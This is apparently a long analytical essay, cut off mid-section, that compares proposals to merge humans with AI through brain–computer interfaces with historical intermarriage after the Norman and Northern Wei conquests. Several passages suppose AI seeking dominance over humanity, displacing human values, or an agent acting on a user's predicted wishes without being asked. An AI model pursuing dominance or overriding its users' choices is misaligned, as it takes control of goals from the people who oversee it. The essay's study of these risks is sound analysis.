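# Merging with AI compared with intermarriage between conquerors and conquered

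## What merging with AI means, and why compare it with intermarriage

When conquerors settle among the people they have defeated and intermarry with them, the children belong to both peoples. After some generations, one of the two identities has often disappeared. Nobody speaks its language at home or counts as one of its members, although its descendants are alive and may be numerous. Either the conquered or the conquerors can be absorbed into the other people in this way.

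Some technologists now propose something similar between people and artificial intelligence (AI). They expect AI systems to surpass human ability, and they suggest that people join with these systems into one agent or one team to avoid conflict or displacement. Any such plan is a merger proposal. *The Merge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses the hope that AI need not take over from people because it can become part of them. In the comparison, AI corresponds to the conqueror because it would have more power, and humanity corresponds to the conquered. If the two sides become one, whose values does the result have?

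### The forms a merger could take

The most literal form is a brain–computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain (read access), sends signals into it (write access), or both. Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, received the first implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company, on January 28, 2024. *The Merge*, Ashlee Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine, describes how a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. Arbaugh can now move a cursor by thinking of where it should go. The story describes read access, since signals travel from the neurons to a computer, though Vance presents it as AI fused into a brain. Subsense, a start-up in Palo Alto, wants write access too. According to International Business Times'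 *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*, users would inhale charged nanoparticles, and a headset containing magnetic coils would control the particles to stimulate neurons or read them. The headset the company has displayed is a non-working mock-up.

A human–AI team is a person and an AI system that produce one piece of work or one decision together. It needs no implant. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, mentions an acquaintance who treats AI as a coworker and hands it the tedious parts of his job. *AI as Part of Self* (2026), a position paper, describes a much closer team, a "coupled epistemic unit" in which person and AI constrain each other and divide the mental labour. Despite the paper's title, this is still a team, because the person remains a separate judge who weighs what the AI contributes against expertise,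 social norms and lived experience.

Cognitive integration goes further, linking person and AI so closely that the person experiences the AI's output as his or her own thought. The usual picture comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has forecast since 2005 that people and machines will merge by 2045. In the 2030s, he predicts, BCIs will bring artificial components into people's decisions, and tiny robots will enter the brain through its capillaries. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report on the forecast, notes that these are predictions and that nobody has demonstrated such capacities. Cognitive integration differs from heavy use in where the thought seems to come from. Torres argues that students who hand their critical thinking to AI are already building it into their cognitive systems, and that losing it might feel to them like a reversible form of brain damage.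 That may be so, but a student who submits a chatbot's essay knows that she did not write it, so she depends on the AI without mistaking its output for her own thinking.

Uploading, the last form, is the hypothetical copying of a person's mind so that it runs on a computer. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told The New Yorker in 2016 that he would love to have this done, and Torres reports that Altman has signed up with a company called Nectome to have it done when he dies. Kurzweil also predicts a "You 2", a simulation that programmers would assemble from the messages, photographs, videos and conversations a person has left on the internet. Unlike an upload, it would imitate the person's memories and manner without copying the mind that produced them.

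These forms differ so much that people who seem to disagree about "the merge" may be talking about different things. Torres, who thinks it has begun, is referring to schoolwork, companionship and office work. The blogger Scott Alexander is thinking of surgery when he writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* that he is confident it will not happen by default. He argues that people have never merged with their tools, and that surgeons could implant swords in people's arms but it would be a terrible idea. To him, a BCI is like a calculator in the head, which is not much better than one in the hand, whereas a real merger would rewire every section of the brain until it was unclear in what sense it was still the owner's. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) makes a related distinction between add-ons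 to the brain and replacements for it, and favours add-ons as a way to keep up with AI because the brain's own constraints limit them less. These add-ons sound closer to Alexander's calculator than to his merger.

Writing is a decent counterexample to Alexander's history. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* describes it as a technology that altered the human mind and made new kinds of thought possible, "an early and radical step in the fusion of tool and toolmaker." If becoming literate counts as a merger, then people can merge with a tool without an implant, and human–AI teams deserve as much attention as brain implants.

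### Values, alignment and absorption

Values are what an agent aims at and weighs when it chooses, as distinct from what it knows. A clerk in a conquered province can learn the conquerors' language, law and bookkeeping without coming to want what the conquerors want. An agent doesn't need feelings or biology to have values in this sense. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) contrasts the goals implicit in AI programs with the intrinsic values that living things acquired by maintaining themselves and evolving. That difference may matter a great deal for how AI behaves, but a goal that steers a program's choices still counts as a value here, wherever it came from.

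AI is aligned if its aims match what the people it serves want, and misaligned if they don't. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* states the ideal more strictly, as values in perfect alignment with humanity's. People could then be confident that the AI would act only to their benefit, which is more than most people ask of a spouse.

In absorption, one side's values and identity disappear into the other's while that side's members or descendants live on. Their survival distinguishes absorption from extermination. Absorption also differs from what sociologists call amalgamation, in which both identities give way to a new one. The textbook chapter *Race and Ethnicity* describes amalgamation as a blending of groups into a hybrid culture, whereas assimilation would have the minority conform to the majority's standards. According to the encyclopedia entry *Assimilation*, the group that merges may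 lose its original identity partially or totally. The entry lists marriage outside the group among the ways even small tribal societies have brought outsiders in, along with adoption, service in the tribe's fighting force and the protection of a patron.

Marriage may be a late step in that process. Migration Policy Institute's *Assimilation Models, Old and New* describes the sequence that the sociologist Milton Gordon proposed in 1964: newcomers adopt the host society's language and culture, form close social relations with its members, marry them in large numbers, and come to identify with the host society, and finally prejudice, discrimination and conflict over values end. European immigrants to the United States generally took three or four generations to complete it. If Gordon had the order right, widespread intermarriage is partly a sign that one group has already adopted much of the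 other's culture. Proposals to merge with AI tend to reverse the order, expecting shared aims to develop after the merger. Gordon was writing about immigrants, who arrive without power over their hosts, so his sequence does not transfer directly to conquest. His successors Richard Alba and Victor Nee also put more emphasis on how the host society changes in turn. Still, the sequence is a reason for caution about assuming that intermarriage causes peace between groups.

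### Three questions in one word

"Merge" can mean that the two sides stop fighting, that their abilities combine, or that their values combine. If one of these happens, the others may or may not happen too.

Two countries that respect a border have stopped fighting without combining anything. Groups can also combine their abilities without sharing values. TeamDay's *Will AI Become Legal Persons?* retells a story from the historian Yuval Noah Harari about mercenaries who fought well, noticed that their hosts' country was rich and its people weak and disunited, and took it over. The hosts and soldiers had combined their abilities but not their aims, so the peace did not last. Harari worries that leaders understand this danger with human soldiers but miss it with AI. Humans and AI could also share values without merging, at least in principle. An aligned AI could run in a data centre with no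 link to anybody's brain and still pursue what people want. Someone who cares only that AI should have human values could therefore aim for alignment and skip the merger.

Only the question about values concerns absorption, and the answer can be hard to see from outside. A couple that never quarrels may really agree, or one partner may have stopped wanting anything different. Likewise, smooth cooperation between a person and an AI is weak evidence about whose values the pair is acting on.

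### Why intermarriage

Advocates of merging usually take their terms from biology and the workplace rather than from marriage. In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Altman writes of two species, one team and "co-evolution". The same language appears in debates about AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks these debates into chains of argument, records three speakers who argued that human–machine futures are not inherently threatening, partly because people and AI can co-evolve and integrate, each needing the other. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) develops the idea into a formal model of "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people, AI systems and institutions affect one another across physical, psychological and social layers.

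Mutualism is a relation between two species, such as bees and flowering plants, in which both gain and each remains a distinct species. The biological vocabulary therefore covers peace and joint ability quite well, but leaves out the case in which one partner turns into the other. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* describes a related danger, an unbounded coupling that people cannot reverse. *Cognition spaces* (2026) comes closer to the missing case by raising the possibility that human-AI pairs could become a new unit of selection. Competition would then favour some pairs over others according to how well each pair does, under pressures "increasingly opaque to human values." If that happened, the human partner's values could erode without anyone intending it.

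The history of intermarriage adds examples of two groups, each with its own aims, that did become one, with opposite outcomes in different cases. No one seems to have published a sustained treatment of the comparison. The relevant material is in two literatures, one by historians and sociologists on marriage and assimilation, the other by engineers, psychologists and philosophers on AI.

The closest comparison to this one is in *Becoming AI*, a lecture at Gresham College in London. Matt Jones (2025) argued there that AI as overlord may be a lesser threat than people becoming more like AI, "more optimised, machinic, patterned, predictable." He described three kinds of assimilation: an extreme kind that alters the body or brain, an everyday kind that happens through ordinary use of digital systems, and a hybrid kind that uses wearable devices such as smart glasses. He compared the everyday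 kind to Rome's influence on the peoples it conquered, whose habits it changed through roads, language, law and commerce. He noted that people have adjusted their speech to machines for decades, first with telephone-style menu options and now with prompts. These examples illustrate his claim but do not measure the effect. The lecture also does not discuss intermarriage, and it describes the Romans only as absorbing other peoples. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* makes a darker comparison, likening Altman's merge to the Borg, the fictional collective in *Star Trek* that forcibly absorbs other species.

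Harari used a different comparison at Davos in January 2026, describing AI systems as immigrants. The Christian Post's *Historian warns AI will take over religion, law* quotes him on "millions of AIs that can write love poems better than us", which would bring benefits as doctors and teachers but also cause problems. In Bernard Marr's retelling, they would change even religion and romance, and most would probably work for an American or Chinese company or state, not for the country that had let them in. Immigrants, however, arrive in a society that can still set terms. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* reports that Harari pressed for a decision now, before it is too late, on whether AI systems may become legal persons, able to hold property and file lawsuits. The immigrant comparison fits a period when people can still refuse. Merger proposals address a later period,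 when AI is the stronger side, so conquest is a better comparison for testing them.

It is less clear that the conqueror would be the AI. In *How We Taught Technology to Program Humans*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff casts the companies in that role, comparing the older platforms to missionaries and OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI arm to conquistadors. This is a serious objection, because if an AI faithfully pursues the aims of the company that owns it, a person who merges with it may take on the company's values. The AI best fits the role of conqueror when it has aims that no human group gave it or can correct.

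The comparison breaks into seven parts, and it could fail at any of them:

- The argument for merging, and what would have to be true for joining with AI to be safer than living beside it.
- The historical record. Military victory did not decide which side disappeared, so something else did.
- Inheritance. Mixed families passed their values on through children, and a person and an AI have none.
- The channel between the partners. Spouses share a household for decades, while a BCI carries only what it can read or write.
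- Influence: whether people move towards the AI they work with more than it moves towards them.
- Control of goals, or whether the human part of a joined system could decide what the whole pursues.
- Competition with AI that has no human partner. If such AI does better, mergers could preserve human values perfectly and still lose out.

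## The case for merging and the assumptions it needs

People who propose merging with AI usually start by predicting that somebody will build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every task, and that nobody will manage to prevent it. They disagree about what would make this bad. Altman fears a conflict between rivals. Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, fears that people will lose any say over the future even if nobody fights them. Kurzweil and Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, think more about what people could gain and how they could keep up. A merger that addressed one of these worries might do nothing about the others.

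### Altman's one team

Altman's 2017 post is short and leaves some steps unstated. With those steps filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. Unless people destroy themselves first, they will build AI that surpasses them, because scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them.
2. Humanity and this AI will both want to be the dominant species, and only one species can be.
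3. Two species that want the same thing, when only one can have it, will come into conflict.
4. Humanity would probably lose, or fade away after serving as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.)
5. Members of one team who all care about each other's well-being have no reason to fight for dominance.
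6. Merging would turn people and AI into such a team.

Therefore, merging is probably the best outcome that people can hope for.

The argument is about what to do if an AI wants dominance. It isn't refuted by the possibility that an AI might not, in which case there is no rivalry to resolve. The weak point is the claim that merging would produce a team whose members care about one another. Altman says everyone should want such a team, but he gives no reason to expect that joining people to AI would make them care about one another. If they didn't, merging would bring the rivals into closer contact without ending the rivalry.

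Altman also thinks the merge has already begun. He argues that phones control what people do, social media feeds control how they feel and search engines control what they think. He admits he finds the algorithms very hard to resist. People improve the algorithms in return, but his examples are a discouraging preview of the future team because nearly all of them involve software steering a person on behalf of whoever chose what the software optimises.

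### The form of a dynastic marriage

Altman's argument for merging resembles the argument for a dynastic marriage. Two royal houses that claim the same throne could fight over it, but if their heirs marry, the couple's child inherits both claims. Neither house then has much reason to go to war, because a descendant of both will rule whichever claim prevails.

Shared membership can remove the motive for war without preserving what each side wanted. A marriage between two houses serves both only if the child cares about both. If she grows up in one parent's court and sees the other parent's country only as a source of taxes, there may still be no war, but the neglected house has lost most of what it would have fought for.

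Some notation makes the gap easier to see. Let H measure how well an outcome serves human values, and A how well it serves the AI's aims. Treat the merged party as one agent that chooses the outcome with the highest value of

w × H + (1 − w) × A

where w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives to the human side. Real agents are messier than this, but the simplification is enough here. With only one agent there is no war at any value of w. That includes w = 0, where the merged party pursues the AI's aims alone and human values have disappeared.

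Would people be right to accept a low w? Suppose they would win a conflict with probability p. Leaving aside the damage from the fighting itself, they should prefer merging if H after the merger is higher than

p × H(victory) + (1 − p) × H(defeat).

When p is close to zero, almost any merger that gives human values some weight passes this test. This supports Altman's case, since a side that faces near-certain defeat should accept poor terms. But he calls the merge "probably our best-case scenario," which is a stronger claim than that it is better than a lost war. To support that claim, he would also have to show that aligned AI that stays separate is harder to achieve, or worse to live with, than a merger in which w stays high.

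People need the merger for safety only if the AI is not already aligned. In that case the merged party inherits both the human aims and the AI's, including some of the AI's that people would never have accepted in a separate machine. Merging looks most useful if it would itself improve the AI's aims.

Strad, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, hopes for roughly that. Strad suggests that if AI became part of people, its motives would be tied to theirs more strongly than if engineers simply programmed the motives in. Strad calls this an intuition that could be wrong, and offers no mechanism. Still, Altman's argument needs a premise like this to explain why the product of a merger would resemble both humans and AI.

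### Buterin's human in every step

Buterin set out his case in an essay of late 2023 and defended it the following year in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. He is less concerned than Altman with what the AI wants, and more concerned with speed and control:

1. Someone will eventually build superintelligent AI, unless a world government becomes powerful enough to stop every small group with a few computers.
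2. People don't trust any organisation with that much power, and they have good reason not to.
3. Many competing AIs would not be a safe substitute. The strongest could pull ahead quickly, and even a stable balance among them would leave people as pets.
4. People who operate their tools by hand cannot hold their own against an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than they do.
5. BCIs would cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and make it less effort to direct the machine.
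6. If people give feedback at each step of a decision, they have less incentive to leave the high-level planning to the AI, so the AI is less likely to do something contrary to human values.

Therefore, people should build tools that extend their own thinking, then BCIs, and eventually perhaps upload their minds.

Merging can begin with ordinary human–AI teamwork, without implants. In Buterin's example, an artist and an AI take turns improving a draft image, instead of the artist typing one request and receiving a finished picture. He also points to a proposed design called the Open Agency Architecture, which splits planning, carrying out plans and interpreting the world into separate components, with human feedback between them.

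Buterin supported the claim about distrust with nine small Twitter polls, which asked whether people would rather see a single group monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see AI delayed by ten years for everyone. A majority chose delay in all nine. Such polls are weak evidence of public opinion, and they support delay at least as well as they support merging. Buterin himself wondered whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing it. His case for merging therefore depends heavily on the claim that no acceptable government could enforce a delay.

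Buterin wants people to survive and to keep a say in the future. In the interview with 80,000 Hours he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9 per cent. Even if people avoid both extinction and a totalitarian government, he argued, they could lose their say because AI systems are so much smarter. If superintelligence is going to run the world, he would like it to be human superintelligence. Wiblin was less troubled. He had enjoyed being a child whose parents arranged things he didn't understand, and could imagine enjoying it again. Buterin replied that people with tens of millions of dollars often keep working when they could retire, and Wiblin answered that people who prefer a quiet life don't make the news. If most people are like Wiblin, Buterin's argument is much weaker for them, because a separate AI that looked after them well would be nearly as good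 as a merger.

Wiblin also doubted that the human part of a merger would have anything to do. He compared it to building a plane around a bird, which wouldn't get anyone from New York to London faster. The pressure that made people adopt AI, in business or between states, would then push them to drop the human part. Buterin answered that flight is easy to specify, whereas success in human affairs often depends on political and social skills that people evolved over a long time. He added that AI developers are already building the plane around a bird, because they train their systems on text and video that people made. This training is a decent reason to think that human knowledge is useful, but a weaker reason to keep a living person in the system, since the AI could learn what people know and then work without them. Buterin conceded that competition might eventually lead people to remove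 the human part.

The faster link would also help less than it seems, because a BCI can shorten the time a command takes to reach the machine but the person still has to think. If the AI thinks a thousand times faster than a person, as in Buterin's example, it could do almost seventeen hours' worth of human thinking while its partner considers a proposal for one minute. The pair could keep the person involved in each step and be slow, or they could save human judgement for a few large decisions and lose the step-by-step involvement that made Buterin's version seem safe.

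*Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses the risks of relying too much on automated systems, and why learning and thinking for oneself may matter more as AI improves. This fits the 2023 argument, because a person who has stopped thinking independently adds little by approving each step. It also discusses "sanctuary technology," which would give people safety and coordination without taking away their freedom.

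### Keeping up

Kurzweil's version is more hopeful than either of these. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that Kurzweil wants to merge the smartphone with the brain because external devices slow people's access to the power of AI. Kurzweil said the whole point of humans is to reach greater frontiers and expand who they are. If the aim is expansion, the merger needs to add abilities but doesn't need to settle a conflict. Kurzweil could get everything he asks for in that article without anyone resolving whose values prevail.

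Ball expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant, and later the equivalent of a company with ten, a hundred or a thousand AI employees. In Hyperdimensional, he argues that augmenting the brain is probably the only way people will keep up with the resulting volume of information and invention. He thinks non-invasive devices, or even a breakthrough in user interface design, may be enough. He adds that AI systems might benefit too, because much human knowledge is tacit (people use it without being able to write it down) and a close link could make it available to the AI. As in Buterin's reply about social skills, the human partner then has something to contribute, at least until the AI has learned it.

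Ball differs most from the others on choice. He expects the merge to be a spectrum, shaped by countless individual decisions, and wants people to be able to opt out partly or altogether. His greatest worry is that this may not be possible. That is a serious problem for his own argument, because if augmentation is the only way to keep up, people who refuse it will fall behind. The right to refuse is therefore worth less the more the argument for merging is true.

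### What the companies are building

Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which is named after the idea of merging. The company announced itself in January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video game developer Gabe Newell and others. Observer reports that it thinks "in decades rather than years" and wants to avoid placing implants in brain tissue. It plans to detect neural activity with ultrasound, using proteins that make the neurons easier to detect. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, the company hasn't explained how the proteins would enter the brain, though gene therapy seems likely. No existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and an adult dose would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

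The company will begin with medical trials, but its larger aim is a device for as many people as possible. One of its co-founders, Alex Blania, told Core Memory that he came to see such a device as being as important as AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the tasks people can). He thinks it would make AGI meaningful to people by widening their experience and helping them imagine and understand more. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) explains the investment by saying that BCIs would be a natural way for anyone to interact with AI, and that each more direct way of expressing intent has made technology more useful. Neither reason has much to do with preventing a war between species. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, Merge Labs had not said publicly which medical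 or commercial applications it plans.

Neuralink has gone much further with patients. Infobae reports that roughly one hundred people have received implanted BCIs in clinical trials, and at least 21 of them have Neuralink's device. Observer put the company's value at $9 billion after a $650 million funding round, and describes its initial aim as helping paralysed people regain autonomy. But Contrary Research traces Musk's interest in founding it to a fear that machines would outpace people, which led him to imagine a fast link allowing "symbiosis" with AI. He has since pictured AI as a further layer of the person's own mind.

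Neuralink has connected an implant to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. The Russian-language news report *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) describes a prototype that engineers tested over 72 hours in the home of a patient whom ALS had left unable to move or speak unaided. The patient silently says "Hey, Neuralink" and formulates a task, and the agent, Grok, takes control of the computer to do it. This could help the patient greatly, but it is ordinary delegation, much like giving Grok a spoken command. The patient decides what to ask for, Grok remains a separate system, and neither one's values have to change.

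Subsense, the company Kurzweil has joined, is at an earlier stage. It has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. Oreskovic reports that it hopes to offer medical uses first and eventually a consumer product. International Business Times reports that its chief executive, Tetiana Aleksandrova, has acknowledged that some of Kurzweil's ideas "still belong to the future."

Conduit's stated ambition comes closest to cognitive integration. The company trains models to turn brain activity, recorded from outside the skull, into text. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines wearing a headband at work in 2027 while a model translates her vague thoughts into instructions for an AI agent. In her forecast, Conduit is also working on write access to the brain by 2030, and by 2035 her AI feels like a sixth sense and another limb, with its ideas reaching her as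 flashes of intuition. She presents this as a future in which AI empowers people instead of replacing them, and calls it optimistic but highly plausible.

One detail in the 2027 scene is less reassuring than she seems to intend. While making coffee, she briefly thinks about what to tell a job candidate at lunch the next day. The agent predicts that she will want an updated chart and starts making one. The lunch was her idea, but she never asked for the chart. This hardly matters for a chart, and a good human assistant might do the same. But if the agent acted on its predictions all day, and on larger decisions, it would be hard to say which of her projects she had chosen.

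Sumner Norman, another co-founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum," because the technology that restores a lost function can later provide a new one. That may well be true of the hardware, but medical success doesn't necessarily bring a merger of values closer. A device that lets a paralysed person move a cursor succeeds if it carries out what the person already wanted. Engineers could perfect such devices without learning whether a BCI can give an AI human concerns or protect a person from acquiring the AI's.

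Because BCIs involve reading from and writing to people's minds, Buterin wanted a security-focused open-source movement to lead their development, rather than closed companies and venture capital funds. But the best-funded efforts so far are private companies, and one of them has an AI developer among its investors.

### The timetable

Merging can protect people from superintelligence only if it happens before superintelligence arrives, or soon enough afterwards that people still have a say. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for around 2029 (Fortune, 2026) and the merger for 2045, so by his timeline people would live beside AI at or above their own level for about sixteen years before merging.

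Altman's statements leave a similar gap between the arrival of superintelligence and the technology for merging. Zvi's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* quotes Altman's June 2025 essay, which said that the takeoff had started and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. Fortune reports that in July 2026 Altman said he was thinking about "the next thing" after superintelligence, for the first time in more than a decade. Merge Labs expects to need decades. Wiblin raised this timing problem with Buterin in 2024, when he thought dangerous AI might be five or ten years away and BCIs further off.

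Supporters could reply that AI will speed up the work. OpenAI expects AI to accelerate Merge Labs' research in neuroscience, bioengineering and device engineering, and a superintelligent AI could presumably do much more. But if people need a superintelligence to build the link, they must rely on its cooperation before they merge with it. If they could count on that cooperation, they would have less need to merge for safety, though Buterin's wish for human agency would still be a reason to do so.

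The other reply is that a cruder merger would be enough. R&D World describes Altman musing about a read-only link that would let him think something and get a response from ChatGPT. This is much less ambitious than full cognitive integration and might arrive much sooner. But it is close to typing without a keyboard, and it is hard to see how it would make two rival species into one team.

### What "merging" leaves unsaid

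Critics can fairly ask what a merger is before asking whether it would work. Even Strad, who likes the idea, finds it unclear what merging with AI means. Existing devices let people do more without seeming to change who they are, but Strad doubts that this would hold for a link to something with its own process of thinking. It is also unclear whether people would understand its reasoning or be able to control it at all.

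This complaint applies most strongly to Altman's proposal. According to Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, humans can form his one team only by becoming digital beings, because a superintelligence cannot become a biological human. Yet Altman's post counts becoming "really close friends with a chatbot" as a form the merge could take. If "merging" covers both the end of biological humanity and a friendship, there isn't yet a definite proposal to assess. The vagueness also makes the argument seem stronger than it is, because chatbot friendship makes merging sound achievable, but only something far more drastic would plausibly remove the rivalry.

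A usable proposal would describe how person and AI are connected, who decides when they disagree, and how the result's values depend on those of each side. Buterin describes the connection in stages and wants people to keep making decisions throughout, so he answers much of the complaint. Ball deliberately leaves the form to individual choice, which is reasonable for a prediction about consumer technology but gives little to test. Bashkansky describes year by year what using the device would be like, but says less about who would decide in a disagreement.

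The most detailed technical path comes from the technologist Trent McConaghy, who calls his programme "bci/acc", short for brain-computer interface accelerationism. The Jim Rutt Show's *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism (bci/acc)* introduces it as an answer to superintelligence, which he put perhaps three to ten years away. In his slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, McConaghy first rejects the alternatives, arguing that people can't cage or unplug a superintelligence and that nobody has a way to slow AI down. He concludes that people need a "competitive substrate," meaning something to run their minds on that can keep pace with AI.

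His path starts with technologies such as smart glasses, eye tracking and non-invasive BCIs for silent messaging. The next stage adds memories that people can record, retrieve and share. Each person would also have a silicon "co-brain" with at least a hundred times the storage and computing power of the biological brain. At first, the slow link between the two would limit the silicon part. Implants or optogenetics (a technique that uses light to control genetically modified neurons) would make the link faster, until the silicon part matched the biological part and then far exceeded it. Eventually, only the silicon part would remain.

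Throughout this, McConaghy insists, "it's all still you," because people are natural-born cyborgs. A bicycle or a keyboard becomes part of whoever uses it, and so would a BCI. The comparison is fair if the co-brain, like a bicycle, has no aims of its own and simply gives the person more memory and speed. But if it contains an AI that weighs and chooses, most of the choosing may take place in silicon as the co-brain far outgrows the biological part. The path specifies the hardware but not w, the weight on human values, so a person could follow every stage and still end up as someone else.

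### Seven assumptions

Together, the arguments for merging rely on the assumptions in the table below, though not every version needs all of them. Kurzweil's hope of expanding human abilities could come true without the first, and Buterin's version wouldn't need it either if the human part really did keep control. Merging as a lasting protection for human values requires more. If a version needed all seven assumptions, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only about 21 per cent. The 80 per cent is only an illustration, and the assumptions are surely not independent. For example, an AI that changes its partner's values more than the partner changes the AI's would probably end up setting the goals as well.

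| Assumption | Why the case for merging needs it | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| A link can carry values | Altman's team has to care about all its members, and Strad hopes that a link will tie the AI's motives to people's | The two sides exchange information and commands but keep separate aims |
| Influence runs from person to AI at least as strongly as the reverse | Human values have to keep a substantial weight in the result | The person gradually adopts the AI's aims, and the merger becomes absorption |
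| The human part can set the goals | Buterin relies on human judgement at each step | The person approves or experiences choices that the AI has made |
| Merged agents can compete with AI alone | Buterin and Ball want people to keep up | Firms and states drop the human partner, as Wiblin expects |
| Merging arrives in time | The merger is supposed to protect people from superintelligence | AI that has not merged with anyone settles the outcome first |
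| Enough people and AIs take part | A dynastic marriage makes peace only between the houses that join it | Conflict continues with the AIs that stay out, or begins between merged and unmerged people |
| Something passes the blend on | The peace has to outlast the first people and AI systems to merge | Human values drop out when the person dies or a company replaces the AI |

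## How intermarriage settled which side was absorbed

A conquered family whose daughter marries one of the conquerors might hope that the children will identify with her people. This is roughly what happened in England, where the Normans' descendants generally considered themselves English by the end of the twelfth century. In Spanish America, the children more often took the conquerors' language and religion. Anyone who expects a merger to make AI more human is counting on something like the English outcome, so it would help to know what caused it and whether intermarriage contributed much.

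Five conquests cover a good range of outcomes, but the evidence is patchy because nobody counted mixed households at the time and almost none of the wives left an account.

### England after 1066

William of Normandy's followers took nearly all the large estates in England. Modern estimates put the settlers in the thousands or low tens of thousands, among roughly two million English people. The mixed marriages that chroniclers mention were mostly between male settlers and English women.

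Richard FitzNigel, in *The Dialogue concerning the Exchequer*, a handbook on the royal treasury from the late 1170s, explains how intermarriage broadened a fine for killing Normans. After the Conquest, he writes, English people ambushed Normans in woods and remote places. Years of torture by the kings and their ministers failed to stop the killings, so the crown began to fine the whole hundred (a local district) where an unknown killer had murdered a Norman, up to £44. At first the hundred paid nothing if the victim was English. By Richard's time, officials imposed the fine for almost any secret killing of a free person, because the two peoples had lived together and intermarried for so long that one could hardly tell them apart.

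Richard is a good source on this because he had spent years at the exchequer and was describing how it worked. His translator warns that he is sometimes weak on the origins of institutions, so his story of how the fine began is less reliable than his account of his own day. He also makes an exception for villeins, the unfree peasants who could not leave their condition without their lords' consent. The law that had once separated Normans from English now separated free people from unfree ones, so it no longer mattered much which parent of a free child of a mixed marriage was Norman.

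If nobody could tell the two peoples apart, either name might have survived. Greenwald takes as a benchmark the Battle of the Standard in 1138, where a coalition that included Yorkshire nobles of continental descent, Flemish mercenaries and local English levies faced a Scottish army. By then, Greenwald argues, the bilingual Normans of England had taken on an English identity while staying proud of their Norman heritage. French outlasted Norman identity. The earliest known French translation of Magna Carta dates from 1215, although *The Role of French in Thirteenth-Century England* describes the language's position in that century as much debated.

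At home, many children of mixed couples probably spoke English first. Orderic Vitalis, a monk and historian, had a French father and an English mother. He recalled that when his father sent him to a Norman monastery at the age of ten, he heard a language he did not understand. One boy is weak evidence about a whole country, but he shows how little a conquering father might pass on if everybody else around the child spoke something else. (Economists have since modelled this contest between parents and surroundings formally.)

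The Normans' assimilation was not inevitable, and Thomas (2003), in *The English and the Normans*, challenges historians' complacency in assuming it was. Hostility between the peoples lasted well into the twelfth century, and the practical incentives favoured the Normans. According to Richard, English people could not claim land by inheritance from before the Conquest, and held only estates they had earned by service or obtained through an agreement with a Norman lord. An observer in 1080 could reasonably have expected ambitious English families to become Norman. King John's loss of Normandy in 1204 may have made the Normans' assimilation final, but it came a generation after Richard wrote, so it cannot have started the process.

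### Northern Wei: marriage as policy

The Tuoba, a clan of a steppe people called the Xianbei, ruled northern China as the Northern Wei dynasty (386–534). No reliable count of the Xianbei survives, but they were a small minority among tens of millions of Chinese.

The dynasty had long used marriage to form alliances with other groups. Soojung Han (2025), in *Cosmopolitanism and imperial women in the Sixteen Kingdoms and the Northern Dynasties*, argues that its rulers knew they governed a mixed population and married into different elites to balance them. She also argues that historians are wrong to see only a steppe people gradually turning Chinese. But for several generations the court put the chosen heir's mother to death so that her relatives could not gain power through him.

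Emperor Xiaowen, who reigned from 471 to 499, went much further. He moved the capital south to Luoyang, appointed Chinese officials and required Chinese dress, names and language. In 496 he chose new principal wives for his six brothers, five of them from leading Chinese families, and reduced the existing wives to concubines. The change also affected children, because Chinese custom ranked a principal wife's sons above a concubine's.

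The language ban of 495 was narrower than its reputation. Choi (2024), in *The Death of a Language?*, shows that it covered only officials under thirty, and only at court. Offenders lost their posts but were not imprisoned. Elite families could still speak Xianbei at home, and Choi finds several that evidently did. Yu Jin, a toddler when the ban began, studied the Chinese classics but also grew up able to negotiate with steppe rebels in their own languages. Meng Wei, a Chinese official from the Luoyang area, learned Xianbei and used it on the northern frontier.

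Another of Choi's examples is less convincing. Changsun Jian, a Xianbei official, spoke through an interpreter when he received an envoy from southern China, and Choi infers that his Chinese was poor. But Changsun may only have wanted to impress a foreigner. Choi's conclusion that the ban failed also depends on what Xiaowen wanted from it, since it never applied to homes. Still, the examples show that an emperor could arrange Chinese marriages and a Chinese-speaking court without changing the language his nobles spoke to their children.

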